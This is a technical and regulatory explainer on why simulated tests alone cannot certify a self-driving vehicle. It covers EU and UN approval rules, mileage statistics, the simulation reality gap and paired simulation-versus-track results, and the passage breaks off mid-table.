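# Why simulation alone does not certify an autonomous system, and how generated test data is checked against records of real hazards

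## Certification, simulated tests and generated data

Certification of a self-driving vehicle is the formal decision that a type of vehicle is safe enough to sell or put into service. The decision is based on evidence that the developer gathers beforehand: design documents, runs on a test track, drives on public roads, and a very large number of simulated tests in which the driving software deals with computer-made traffic. Software also produces a growing share of the material in those simulated tests, including artificial camera images of streets, fictional drivers, and entire dangerous situations that nobody recorded. Engineers call this material generated, or synthetic, data.

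No authority can guarantee that a vehicle will never crash, so certification determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable compared with some benchmark. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle doing comparable work in comparable situations.

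### Approval by an authority, certification by the manufacturer

The EU uses type approval, in which an authority decides before sale whether a type of vehicle meets the rules. The manufacturer submits documents and a statement that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The authority, or a testing body acting for it, then checks whether the argument makes sense and whether the manufacturer built what the documents describe. It chooses test conditions, such as the car's speed or the lane's curvature, and conducts or witnesses a minimum set of physical tests, because the European Commission does not allow approval on simulation alone. It also audits how the company manages safety, and the resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety over its lifetime. These are the rules as the Commission adopted them in 2022; it has amended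 them since.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle type before sale. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate afterwards and order a recall. Some states, including California, require their own permits for driverless operation. A developer in Europe has to persuade an outsider before the first sale, whereas under self-certification the first people to judge a simulated result may be colleagues of those who produced it, and the regulator may look at it only after something has gone wrong.

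### The basic terms, in one cut-in

Suppose a driverless car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A van in the next lane, travelling at 22 metres per second, moves into the car's lane 24 metres ahead of its front bumper. Engineers call this a cut-in. The car is closing on the van at 8 metres per second, so if neither changes speed, they will collide in 24 / 8 = 3 seconds. This is the time to collision, a common measure of how urgent a situation is.

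The response has to come from the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task under stated conditions without a human driver. The European Commission splits the driving task into operational functions, which work over milliseconds (how hard to brake for the van), and tactical functions, which work over seconds (whether to change lane instead). The driving task does not include choosing the destination.

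The "stated conditions" are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. This car's ODD might include motorways by day and night, in rain, at up to 120 km/h, but exclude snow. If the van cuts in during a snowstorm, the developer has made no claim that the car can drive normally in those conditions. The developer must still explain how the system copes when it reaches the edge of its ODD, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop.

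A scenario describes the road, the conditions and what each road user does over a short period. The cut-in above is one scenario, and small changes turn it into a very different test. With a gap of 80 metres, it is everyday traffic, which the Commission classes as nominal. With a gap of 10 metres, heavy rain and low sun shining into the cameras, it is a critical scenario. If the forward radar fails just as the van moves over, it is a failure scenario.

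A safety case is a structured argument, with claims and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the car is no more dangerous than a human driver on this motorway. A narrower claim about cut-ins would support it, backed by simulated runs, track tests, crash records, and reasons for thinking that they apply to this car on this road. The Commission wants both an overall target and a comparison with human driving for each safety-relevant scenario. A good average alone could hide poor performance in one scenario, such as cut-ins. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, draws a related distinction between its published crash statistics, which measure past performance on the road, and the methods in its safety case, which determine whether a system is ready to be deployed.

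### Forms of virtual test

The developer can stage the same cut-in with varying amounts of real equipment. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes four arrangements.

In a model-in-the-loop test, everything is a computational model, including the driving logic. An engineer might use one to check whether a braking rule could avoid the van at all, before anyone has written the final program. A software-in-the-loop test runs the actual ADS software on the simulated motorway. This type of test is the easiest to copy across thousands of computers.

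Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical equipment, such as the electronic control unit that will be installed in the car. The van remains virtual, but the calculations run on the real processor, so the test includes its delays. When the car is closing on the van at 8 metres per second, every extra tenth of a second of computing time uses up 0.8 metres of the 24-metre gap. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a physical car drives or runs on rollers while some or all of its surroundings are virtual. For example, the car can use its real tyres and brakes to stop for a van that exists only as signals in its sensor system.

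Labels such as "hardware in the loop" and "vehicle in the loop" are less precise than they sound. In *Using simulation*, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai describe tests of a self-driving golf cart that ran on rollers in a laboratory, facing a panel that showed a person or a car. They count this as hardware in the loop, but because the whole vehicle was on the rollers, another engineer could reasonably have called it vehicle in the loop. Lambertenghi and colleagues avoid this problem by considering six parts of a test separately: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's own position, the braking and steering, and the computer with its driving software. Any of these can be real or simulated, so a test report that gives only the label leaves out most of what a reader needs.

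A second distinction, between open-loop and closed-loop tests, applies to all four forms. Suppose a car's cameras recorded this van while a human was driving. A developer can play the recording to the ADS and check whether it detects the van and commands braking. This is an open-loop test, because the surroundings do not respond to what the system does. Even if the ADS brakes hard, the next image still shows the van at whatever distance the human driver left. In a closed-loop test, braking slows the simulated car, and the next image shows that the gap has stopped shrinking.

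Open-loop tests need few resources and use real images, so they are good for checking detection. They are much weaker at showing whether the car hits the van, which is the main question for certification. A slightly late brake command is one wrong entry in an open-loop log, but in closed loop it leaves the car nearer to the van and moving faster, with a harder decision to make next. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which the two kinds of test disagreed about which inputs cause failures. Some tests fall between the two. A simulator may let the car's own movement respond to its commands while the van keeps to its recorded path, even if that means driving straight through the car.

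### Three kinds of generated data

"Generated data" can mean sensor data, the behaviour of road users, or a whole scenario. A single test may contain all of them or only one, and each can be wrong independently of the others.

Generated sensor data are the camera images, radar returns or laser measurements that the ADS receives. The older method is to build a virtual scene and calculate what a sensor would register there. Newer methods learn from recordings. Image translation makes a plain computer rendering look like a photograph, and neural rendering reconstructs a filmed scene so that software can show it from a new position. A developer with a recording of the van at 40 metres can then produce the view from 24. The image may look perfect, but no camera recorded the van from that position. Lambertenghi and colleagues class such images as synthetic, however much real footage went into the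 model.

Generated behaviour is what the other road users do. In the simplest version, the van follows a script, moving over at a fixed moment and holding 22 metres per second. In a more complex model, often one trained on recorded traffic, the van's driver reacts to the car. How the driver reacts greatly affects the difficulty of the test. A simulated driver who always abandons the manoeuvre when the car fails to give way makes the ADS look safer than it is. One who never reacts may produce crashes that real people would avoid.

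The third kind is a whole scenario, which an engineer can write by hand, software can rebuild from driving logs or crash reports, or a program can produce by varying the numbers in a template. For example, the cut-in with sixteen speeds for the van, twelve gaps, five durations for the lane change, and a wet or dry road gives 16 × 12 × 5 × 2 = 1,920 versions of one manoeuvre. In the EU rules, the European Commission wants the values in critical scenarios to cover what is reasonably foreseeable, including values not already in the databases, and it requires the manufacturer to support its assumptions with evidence such as data collection or research on real accidents. A generated scenario may therefore go beyond the record, but the developer must explain why the extra cases are plausible.

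### Why developers simulate, and the mileage arithmetic

Developers use simulation partly for practical reasons. They cannot ask a real van driver to cut in dangerously 1,920 times, and a road test that exposes a fatal flaw may kill someone. A simulated hazard is repeatable and relatively cheap, and many copies can run at once. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) was already reporting tens of billions of simulated miles alongside tens of millions on public roads.

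The other reason is statistical. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety through driving alone. Their benchmark was the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles.

The calculation takes the best possible outcome, a test fleet that kills nobody. If the true rate is *F* deaths per mile, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and the chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *F*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Even a system exactly as deadly as human drivers would show a clean record for a while, by luck. The question is how long the clean record must be before luck of that kind has only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for a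 very small *F*,

*n* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *F* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

If a developer's vehicles drive about 275 million miles without a death, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the fatality rate is no worse than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the minimum, since a single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

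Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet performing at the human level would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe 96 deaths, before its death rate could be estimated to within 20%. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the injury rate lies below that level.

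The blog Driverless Future objected in 2016 that the RAND calculation counts deaths when it should count fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. This is a fair point about what a "failure" is, but it doesn't make road testing practical. Counting crashes, the blog calculated that even 50% confidence would require 67 million miles, compared with about 64 million at the RAND rate.

Autonomous fleets have grown since 2016, when Google's had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and by late October the total had passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to Fraga (2026) in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. Waymo's fleet is the largest with a public count, but that comparison is limited because American companies must report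 crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

Waymo's fleet has now driven 300 million miles, passing the 275 million in RAND's benchmark, a distance that looked out of reach ten years ago. Its record on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. But the mileage does not settle the question of deaths. RAND's figure requires a record with no deaths, while Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. RAND's benchmark also covers every kind of American road and vehicle, and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in a handful of cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A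 Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in state data that nearly half of the company's miles carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants who could die, so these miles lower the deaths per mile without any improvement in the driving.

### When the software changes

The formula also requires *F* to stay the same from the first mile to the last, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice because developers change their software all the time. For example, an update might stop the car from braking for harmless objects such as drifting plastic bags. If the developer achieved this by making the system wait for more certainty before braking, the car may also brake later for the van, and miles driven under the old version don't prove otherwise.

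Waymo reported 220.6 million driverless miles at the end of March 2026, and its fleet added about 51 million more by the end of June. At that pace, a single version of the software would take about 16 months to accumulate 275 million miles. A developer is unlikely to leave its software unchanged for that long, especially if it has found a fault to fix.

How much the old miles should count is a matter of judgement. Safety researchers discussed this in December 2025 in a mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. One contributor agreed with the researcher Phil Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume the system hasn't changed, but thought the calculation worth doing as a best case. A safety claim that fails even when every past mile counts in full is too optimistic. The same contributor preferred to ask how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim on other grounds.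 This is closer to how a safety case works, because developers always know something about a car besides its mileage.

The approval rules also tie the evidence to a specific version of the system. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must give the software a new identification when a change alters a function the rules cover. It must also notify the authority of sensor changes, which then undergo further assessment.

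Simulation lets the developer run all 1,920 cut-ins on the old software and again on the new, and look for any that got worse, which engineers call regression testing. This works only if the software is the one thing that differs between the two runs, and Ryan and colleagues found with their golf cart that this is not a safe assumption. Their fully virtual simulator could process only about 57 seconds of driving in a minute, so the delay built up as a test went on. The timing also varied between runs of the same test. If a cart brakes later after an update, the new software may be slower to react, or the simulator may have delivered the picture of the obstacle late.

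## The argument and the rules against approval on simulation alone

A simulator that delivers images late can make a safe car look slow to react. It is worse for an approval authority if a car passes in simulation and then hits something on the road. The argument against approving a vehicle on simulated results alone is about how anyone could rule out this second error, and it has four premises and a conclusion.

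1. A simulated result carries over to the road only where the simulator matches reality in the things that decide the result.
2. Engineers know how good the match is only for conditions in which they have compared the simulator with real measurements.
3. They have made the fewest comparisons in dangerous conditions.
4. Approval covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), including its dangerous conditions.
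5. Simulated results alone therefore cannot support approval.

The requirements in the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles rest on much of the same reasoning, though the wording here is not the Commission's.

### From one wet cut-in to the whole ODD

When the van cuts in 10 metres ahead in heavy rain, the car is closing on it at 8 metres per second. If the car's brakes take half a second to engage, the gap shrinks by 4 metres in that time. If the car then slows by *a* metres per second every second, the gap shrinks by a further 8² / (2*a*) metres before the car matches the van's speed.

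On a dry road, with *a* = 8, that further distance is 4 metres, and the car stops closing on the van with 2 metres to spare. If the rain halves the braking, so that *a* = 4, the car needs 8 metres but has only 6, and it hits the van at a relative speed of 4 metres per second.

Now suppose an engineer set up the simulated tyres from dry-road measurements. The simulated car passes a test in which the real car would crash. Comparing the two cars in a milder test, with a 24-metre gap, might not expose the error, because both would avoid the van. To find it, the engineer would have to compare the distance left over, which is 16 metres in the simulator and 12 in reality.

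A simulator doesn't have to match reality in every respect. A van's colour doesn't affect braking distance, though it may affect whether a camera can pick the van out against a grey road. Every model leaves things out, and the European Commission notes in its definitions that this assumes the missing parts don't significantly affect the intended use. Somebody has to check that assumption against real measurements.

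The claim that engineers know a simulator matches reality only where they have compared the two is too strong if read strictly. If the simulator reproduces a car's braking at 20 and at 30 metres per second on the same road, few engineers would insist on a separate comparison at 25. Going from a dry road to a flooded one is a much bigger step, because water between tyre and road changes how the tyre grips. The Commission allows inference beyond the compared conditions, but the manufacturer has to justify it. An assessment of the simulation tools must "define the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used", and the manufacturer must choose its comparison scenarios well enough that the tools will perform in the same way outside them. The argument still holds as long as the dangerous cases are far from the compared ones, and combinations such as heavy rain, low sun and a very short gap often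 are.

Few comparisons between simulation and reality cover dangerous conditions, because these are rare in traffic and staging them could put people at risk. Under the Commission's rules, tests must not endanger the staff involved, and they must avoid significant damage to the vehicle where other means of validation exist. The Commission permits simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track or in real traffic. This is sensible, but developers then rely most on simulation for the conditions where they have the least real data to check it against.

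This premise is also the one most likely to weaken with time. A robotaxi company with hundreds of millions of driverless miles will have recorded far more sudden cut-ins than a developer with a few test cars, and it can check its simulator against each cut-in. Such a company could one day have good evidence that its simulator is accurate in many dangerous conditions. But that evidence would come from real roads, so its case for approval would no longer rest on simulation alone.

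The certificate applies throughout the operational design domain (ODD) that the manufacturer declares, including places and conditions where nobody tested the vehicle. For untested conditions that may occur there, the Commission requires the manufacturer to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains safely controlled. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that once the authority has granted approval, no further verification tests should be needed in the individual locations the ODD includes. If the manufacturer adds a location later, the authority must amend the approval and may ask for more tests.

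A manufacturer can make its task easier by declaring a smaller ODD. If it excludes heavy rain, it no longer has to show that the car copes with the van in a downpour, but it must then provide separate evidence that the car stops safely at the edge of the ODD.

### Physical tests cannot cover the ODD either

A defender of simulation can apply the same reasoning to road and track tests. The cut-in had 1,920 versions, and a track crew that staged 20 a day would need 96 days to test one version of the software on that manoeuvre. Driving in ordinary traffic isn't a practical alternative, as Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures showed. A track test is also a kind of model. The European Commission lets testers replace other road users with soft dummies and moving platforms, provided these look right to the car's sensors, so the van that cuts in may be a foam block on wheels. If incomplete coverage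 disqualifies simulation, it also disqualifies road and track tests, and no authority could ever approve a driverless car.

The objection is correct about coverage, but it doesn't contradict the conclusion here, which is only that simulation alone is not enough. A developer can still use simulated results for the great majority of those 1,920 cut-ins. The authority also needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the simulator being right.

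Physical tests can supply it because they use the real tyres, brakes, sensors and computer. A wet track test with a 10-metre gap doesn't depend on a model of wet tyres. The authority must still infer from a test with a foam van on a track how the system would respond to a steel one on a motorway, but that is a smaller inference than one from a computer model. The test also provides a measurement for checking the simulator. If the engineer in the example had run it once, it would have exposed the wrong tyre data and the error they caused in every other simulated cut-in on a wet road.

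A harder version of the objection is that combining the methods doesn't solve the problem, because all of them are weakest in the same conditions. A violent cut-in at motorway speed in heavy rain is difficult to stage, rare on the road, and hard to simulate with confidence. This seems right, so even a mix of evidence leaves some conditions in which nobody has direct knowledge of what the car will do, and somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Authorities therefore also ask for a safety case, audit the manufacturer's safety management, and require reports after approval.

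### The EU's bar and its minimum tests

Under the Commission's 2022 regulation, approval testing may draw on simulations, manoeuvres on a test track and drives in real traffic, but it "may not be based solely on computer simulations" (Annex III, Part 3, point 8). At the time of approval, the authority must conduct or witness at least the tests that the regulation lists. Part 2 of the same annex bars manufacturers from substituting simulation for the physical tests in Part 3, so even an excellent simulator does not exempt them from those tests.

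Thirteen groups of tests follow. The heading of point 8 assigns the first ten to a track or the road and does not mention the other three.

| Test | Place | Examples of what the vehicle must handle |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Track | At least five minutes in lane, with a swerving vehicle ahead and another close alongside |
| Lane changing | Track | Merging where a lane ends or into an occupied lane, with vehicles approaching from behind |
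| Road layouts | Road | T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts |
| Traffic rules and infrastructure | Road | Speed signs, traffic lights, an officer's order to stop, pedestrian crossings, roadworks |
| Obstacles in the lane | Track | A stationary car, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h |
| Harmless objects | Track | A manhole lid or small branch, without braking harder than 5 m/s² |
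| Following another vehicle | Track | A lead vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more |
| Cut-in | Track | Cars, motorcycles and bicycles moving into the lane at various distances and speeds |
| Cut-out | Track | A stationary obstacle that comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves |
| Parking | Road | Sloping or tight spaces, and another vehicle taking the space |
| Driving in a parking facility | Not assigned | A pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction |
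| Motorways | Not assigned | Entries, exits and toll stations |
| Changing between manual and automated driving | Not assigned | With and without a driver present, with doors open and closed |

Only the tests that fit the declared ODD apply, so a system that parks cars in a garage is not tested on the motorway. The cut-in tests must include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions. The requirement on harmless objects guards against needless braking. A developer could make its car look very safe in the obstacle tests by having it brake hard for everything, but the car would fail this requirement when it braked hard for a branch.

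Separately from this list, the authority must check selected functions on a track, observe the car's general behaviour in real traffic, and test how it reacts to faults. Engineers imitate a failure inside a component by feeding it false signals. The authority must also test situations especially hard for the car's detection and decision-making, such as a hard-to-see object or an absent remote operator.

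The words "at least the following tests" do not settle how many of the listed physical tests the authority must run or watch. Ciuffo and colleagues read the list as covering all the tests carried out for approval, mainly by the manufacturer. On their reading, the authority must do some physical testing but can choose which tests to conduct or witness. They also say that the binding text prevails wherever their guidance conflicts with it. The binding text reads more naturally as a requirement to attend every relevant test. Two national authorities could therefore do quite different amounts of checking, each citing a Commission document, though both readings require physical tests for approval.

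Ciuffo and colleagues consider it crucial that the authority approve the simulation methods before the manufacturer uses them in the approval procedure. The authority may run its own physical tests to check the simulator, under the credibility requirements described in a later section.

### What changed in March 2026

Driverless vehicles have so far reached the EU market through a small-series scheme, which limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission prepared to lift that limit for one use, automated valet parking, in an amendment dated 3 March 2026 (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*). In automated valet parking, the car parks itself and later returns to its user.

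The original rules covered valet parking only for "dual mode" vehicles, which a person can also drive, and only in predefined parking facilities. The amendment extends them to any vehicle with an automated parking feature, within whatever operational design domain (ODD) the manufacturer defines for it. It adds Annex V, which sets requirements and tests specifically for parking. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, whereas the general rules accept that some collisions caused by cut-ins are unavoidable.

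In the new tests, testers place the smallest road user that the system can detect and react to in awkward spots, including behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. Testers also cover sensors, interrupt the wireless link and cause a fault in the garage's own equipment.

The Commission did not change the rule against approval by simulation alone. Its changes to Annex III replaced a diagram and reworded a requirement on suppliers and other organisations. The parking requirements apply in addition to the general ones, so simulated tests alone are not enough even for a car that drives through a garage at walking pace.

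### The two UN texts of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, voted for two texts on automated driving. One, UN Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. The other, a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. The negotiators intended to put the same technical requirements into both.

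Those requirements rely less on fixed tests than the EU's do. Japan's representative told the forum's March session that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page of summaries and minutes. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found no numerical performance limits in the draft GTR. The draft requires, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the manufacturer has to argue in its safety case that the car meets such requirements.

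The manufacturer must still test in three ways. The summary of the GTR in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists "virtual, track, and real-world testing" as parts of a required validation. When the forum voted, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) quoted the responsible UN commission as saying that manufacturers must prove their systems "through simulation, track testing, and real-world trials". Because all three methods are required, a manufacturer cannot rely on simulation alone, whether or not a separate rule bans it. The UN approach requires more than the EU's here, since the European Commission permits simulation but does not require it.

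None of these descriptions includes a ban worded like the EU's, and the authority's own duties appear to be lighter. Sidley wrote that authorities "may require demonstrations, audits, or additional testing" to back up a manufacturer's claims. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of draft Regulation 185's paragraph on confirmatory testing, the assessor's own check on the manufacturer's results. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, that check may itself be virtual if it stays within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. The UN rules therefore seem to require the manufacturer to test physically but not to require the authority to conduct or witness a physical test, so an authority could approve a car that its own staff had never seen drive.

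Whether this is a serious weakness depends on what the confirmatory test is for. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed in the same month that the test's purpose should be to verify that the manufacturer's testing was accurate, except for road tests that nobody can repeat exactly. A rerun in the manufacturer's simulator can show that the manufacturer reported its results honestly, but it uses the same tyre model, so it can't show that the model is right for a wet road. To check that, the assessor would have to rely on the manufacturer's physical tests or ask for new ones.

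The forum has not settled how authorities should interpret these provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a guidance document for both texts was still a draft after a September meeting of the forum's working party on automated vehicles and could be adopted in March 2027.

### Legal status of the UN texts

The United Nations (2026) still called Regulation 185 a draft in its formal notice of 30 July. Under the 1958 agreement, governments can object after the forum votes. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months of the notice, and it will enter into force on the day of its adoption. Press reports in June described the rules as already adopted, and UN News expected them to enter into force "in roughly one month", but this was wrong for Regulation 185.

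The six months end at the end of January 2027. Regulation 185 is therefore not in force in early December 2026, and no manufacturer can hold an approval under it. The summary at the top of The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027 as the effective date, which fits the notice much better. A country that objects stays outside the regulation, and one that agrees can still give notice that it will not start applying it on the first day.

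The forum's members established the GTR on 24 June by a consensus vote of twelve parties, including China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. But a GTR does not change any country's law by itself. Each party is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of it, and a party that concludes it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Governments can also set stricter rules. China told the forum's working party in January that it was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions of its own.

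### Driver assistance, Britain and the United States

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the human driver remains responsible. It combines physical tests and simulation in much the same way. In the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, one annex specifies physical tests and the next explains how to assess the credibility of simulation tools. Regulators thus want physical tests even when a human driver serves as a backup.

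Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies for authorisation as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act ties the government's safety principles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, nearly the same benchmark the UN negotiators chose. It contains no list of minimum tests and leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to later regulations, so it does not settle how much of the evidence may be simulated.

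In the United States, regulators rarely face this question before a vehicle is sold, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley noted in March 2026 that no federal regulation yet covered automated driving systems specifically, and wrote that the country "almost certainly will not" copy the GTR into its rules. One difficulty is that federal vehicle safety standards must by law be specific and objective, while a safety case is an argument that somebody must judge. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles.

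An American developer could therefore decide largely on simulated evidence that its software drives safely enough, if the states where it operates allow it. The vehicle would still have to meet the ordinary federal standards. In comments to NHTSA on the draft GTR, the advocacy group Consumer Reports (2026) warned that adopting safety cases would not fix this without independent assessment, because they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It asked the agency to evaluate the claims itself, require outside experts to verify them, or find some other independent check.

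## How a simulated pass can be wrong on the road

Rerunning a developer's simulations can't show whether the car would behave the same way on the road. Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real one. In the wet cut-in, the gap came from the dry-road tyre data.

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from related ideas such as fidelity and realism. Fidelity is how accurately a model represents chosen properties of the real thing, so a tyre model can have high fidelity on dry asphalt but low fidelity in rain. Realism is a looser resemblance, so a simulated street may look convincing to a person and still send the wrong reflections back to a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

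Engineers call a simulated test flaky if it gives different results when repeated. Flakiness makes the reality gap harder to measure, but it is a separate problem, because a simulator that models tyre grip only for dry roads can give the same wrong result for a wet road on every run.

### Six places where the gap arises

The gap between simulation and road can come from any of the six parts of a test that may be real or simulated. In the simulated cut-in at 10 metres on a dry road, the car needs 8 metres and has 2 to spare. Each row of this table changes one thing in the real test and keeps the rest as it was in the simulation.

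| Part of the test | What differs in reality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Road and weather | The road slopes downhill by 5% | 1.7 metres to spare |
| Other road users | The van moves over at 20 metres per second instead of 22 | Collision |
| Sensing | Low sun hides the van from the camera for 0.3 seconds | Collision |
| The car's own position | The estimate is half a metre off, so for another half-second the van appears to be in its old lane | Collision |
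| Braking and steering | Worn tyres slow the car by 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 0.7 metres to spare |
| Computer and software | The processor in the car takes 0.1 seconds longer | 1.2 metres to spare |

An engineer who checked the slope, the tyres and the processor separately would find each difference harmless, but together they use up 2.6 metres and the car hits the van.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the simulated computer is 0.1 seconds too slow and the simulated brakes are too strong, at 10 m/s² instead of 8. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the simulated car and the real one both need exactly 8 metres to stop. At 16 metres per second, the real car needs 24 metres and the simulated one only 22.4. A good match in one test is therefore weak evidence that each part of the simulator is right. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that even when each part matches reality, the whole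 system may not, because timing and feedback affect how the parts work together.

### How a tenth of a second changes a verdict

A discrepancy between the simulation and the road matters to certification only if it changes what the car does in a way that alters the test result. A small timing error can cause such a change.

Suppose the driving software waits to brake hard until the time to collision falls to 1.05 seconds, so that the car doesn't brake for every van that is about to speed up. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the car starts braking hard when the gap is 8.4 metres. It needs 8 metres, so it passes the simulated test with 0.4 metres to spare.

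In the real car, the images reach the software 0.1 seconds later than they do in the simulator. The gap to the van shrinks by 0.8 metres in that time, so the car reacts at 7.6 metres instead of 8.4. It hits the van at a relative speed of about 2.5 metres per second, failing a test it passed in simulation. Any extra delay above 0.05 seconds would have caused a collision.

If the software braked at 1.5 seconds instead, the same delay would cut the margin from 4 metres to 3.2 and the car would still pass. The seriousness of a 0.1-second delay therefore depends on the software and the scenario. Similarly, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that better image quality may not change a car's behaviour. They want evidence of how a discrepancy affects the car's behaviour and how that behaviour affects the verdict. A developer who reports that new rendering halved the difference between real and simulated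 images has provided evidence only about the images.

Timing faults of roughly this size occur in practice. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) describes a pedestrian-warning system connected to a simulator that sent a message every 40 milliseconds. The system missed about one message in five, and each miss left it without fresh information for 80 milliseconds. At the van's closing speed, the extra 40 milliseconds amount to 0.32 metres, most of the margin in the example. To deal with the fault, the researchers ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They found that the lost messages then made no difference.

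### False confidence and false alarms

A system can pass a test in simulation but fail in the same situation in reality, which is called false confidence, or it can fail in simulation but pass in reality, which is called a false alarm. To find out how often each happens, a developer has to run the same tests in simulation and in reality. Here are invented results for 200 paired tests.

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality | Total |
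|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 170 | 6 | 176 |
| Fails in simulation | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

Simulation and reality agree in 180 of the 200 tests, or 90%, but the simulator misses 6 of the 16 real failures. A simulator that passed the car every time would agree with reality more often, in 92% of the tests, because the car passes 184 of them in reality. A developer could also raise the agreement to 98% by adding 800 easy tests that the car passes both in simulation and in reality, but the simulator would still miss the same 6 failures.

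An authority might instead ask what share of the simulated passes are wrong, which here is 6 of 176, or 3.4%. This share depends on how hard the tests are. If the car really failed half of them and the simulator's error rates stayed the same, about 29% of the simulated passes would be wrong. A low share in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that simulated passes can be trusted in dangerous situations.

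False alarms are less dangerous, but they waste engineers' time on crashes that would never happen. In response, engineers may also make the software brake earlier, and the real car may then brake needlessly in traffic.

A developer can reduce false confidence by requiring a wider margin in simulation than on the road. If the simulated car had to finish at least a metre from the van, it would have failed the test with the late images, where it finished only 0.4 metres away. With the wider margin, the simulated car would also fail some tests that the real car passes. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this may be acceptable where false confidence is the more serious error, as long as the developer reports the extra false alarms. They recommend publishing the full table of paired results, with routine cases separated from those close to the pass mark.

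### Simulated cases rerun on a track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment of this kind, which used a real Lincoln saloon on a Californian test track. The car ran Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. It turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy began to cross, hesitated and went on.

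The researchers built a simulated copy of the track from laser scans and photographs. They then generated 1,294 versions of the crossing by varying when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the pedestrian hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in about 2% of the simulated runs.

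The seven versions chosen for the track were two that failed in simulation, three that narrowly passed, and two that passed comfortably. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for the runs.

| | Safe runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
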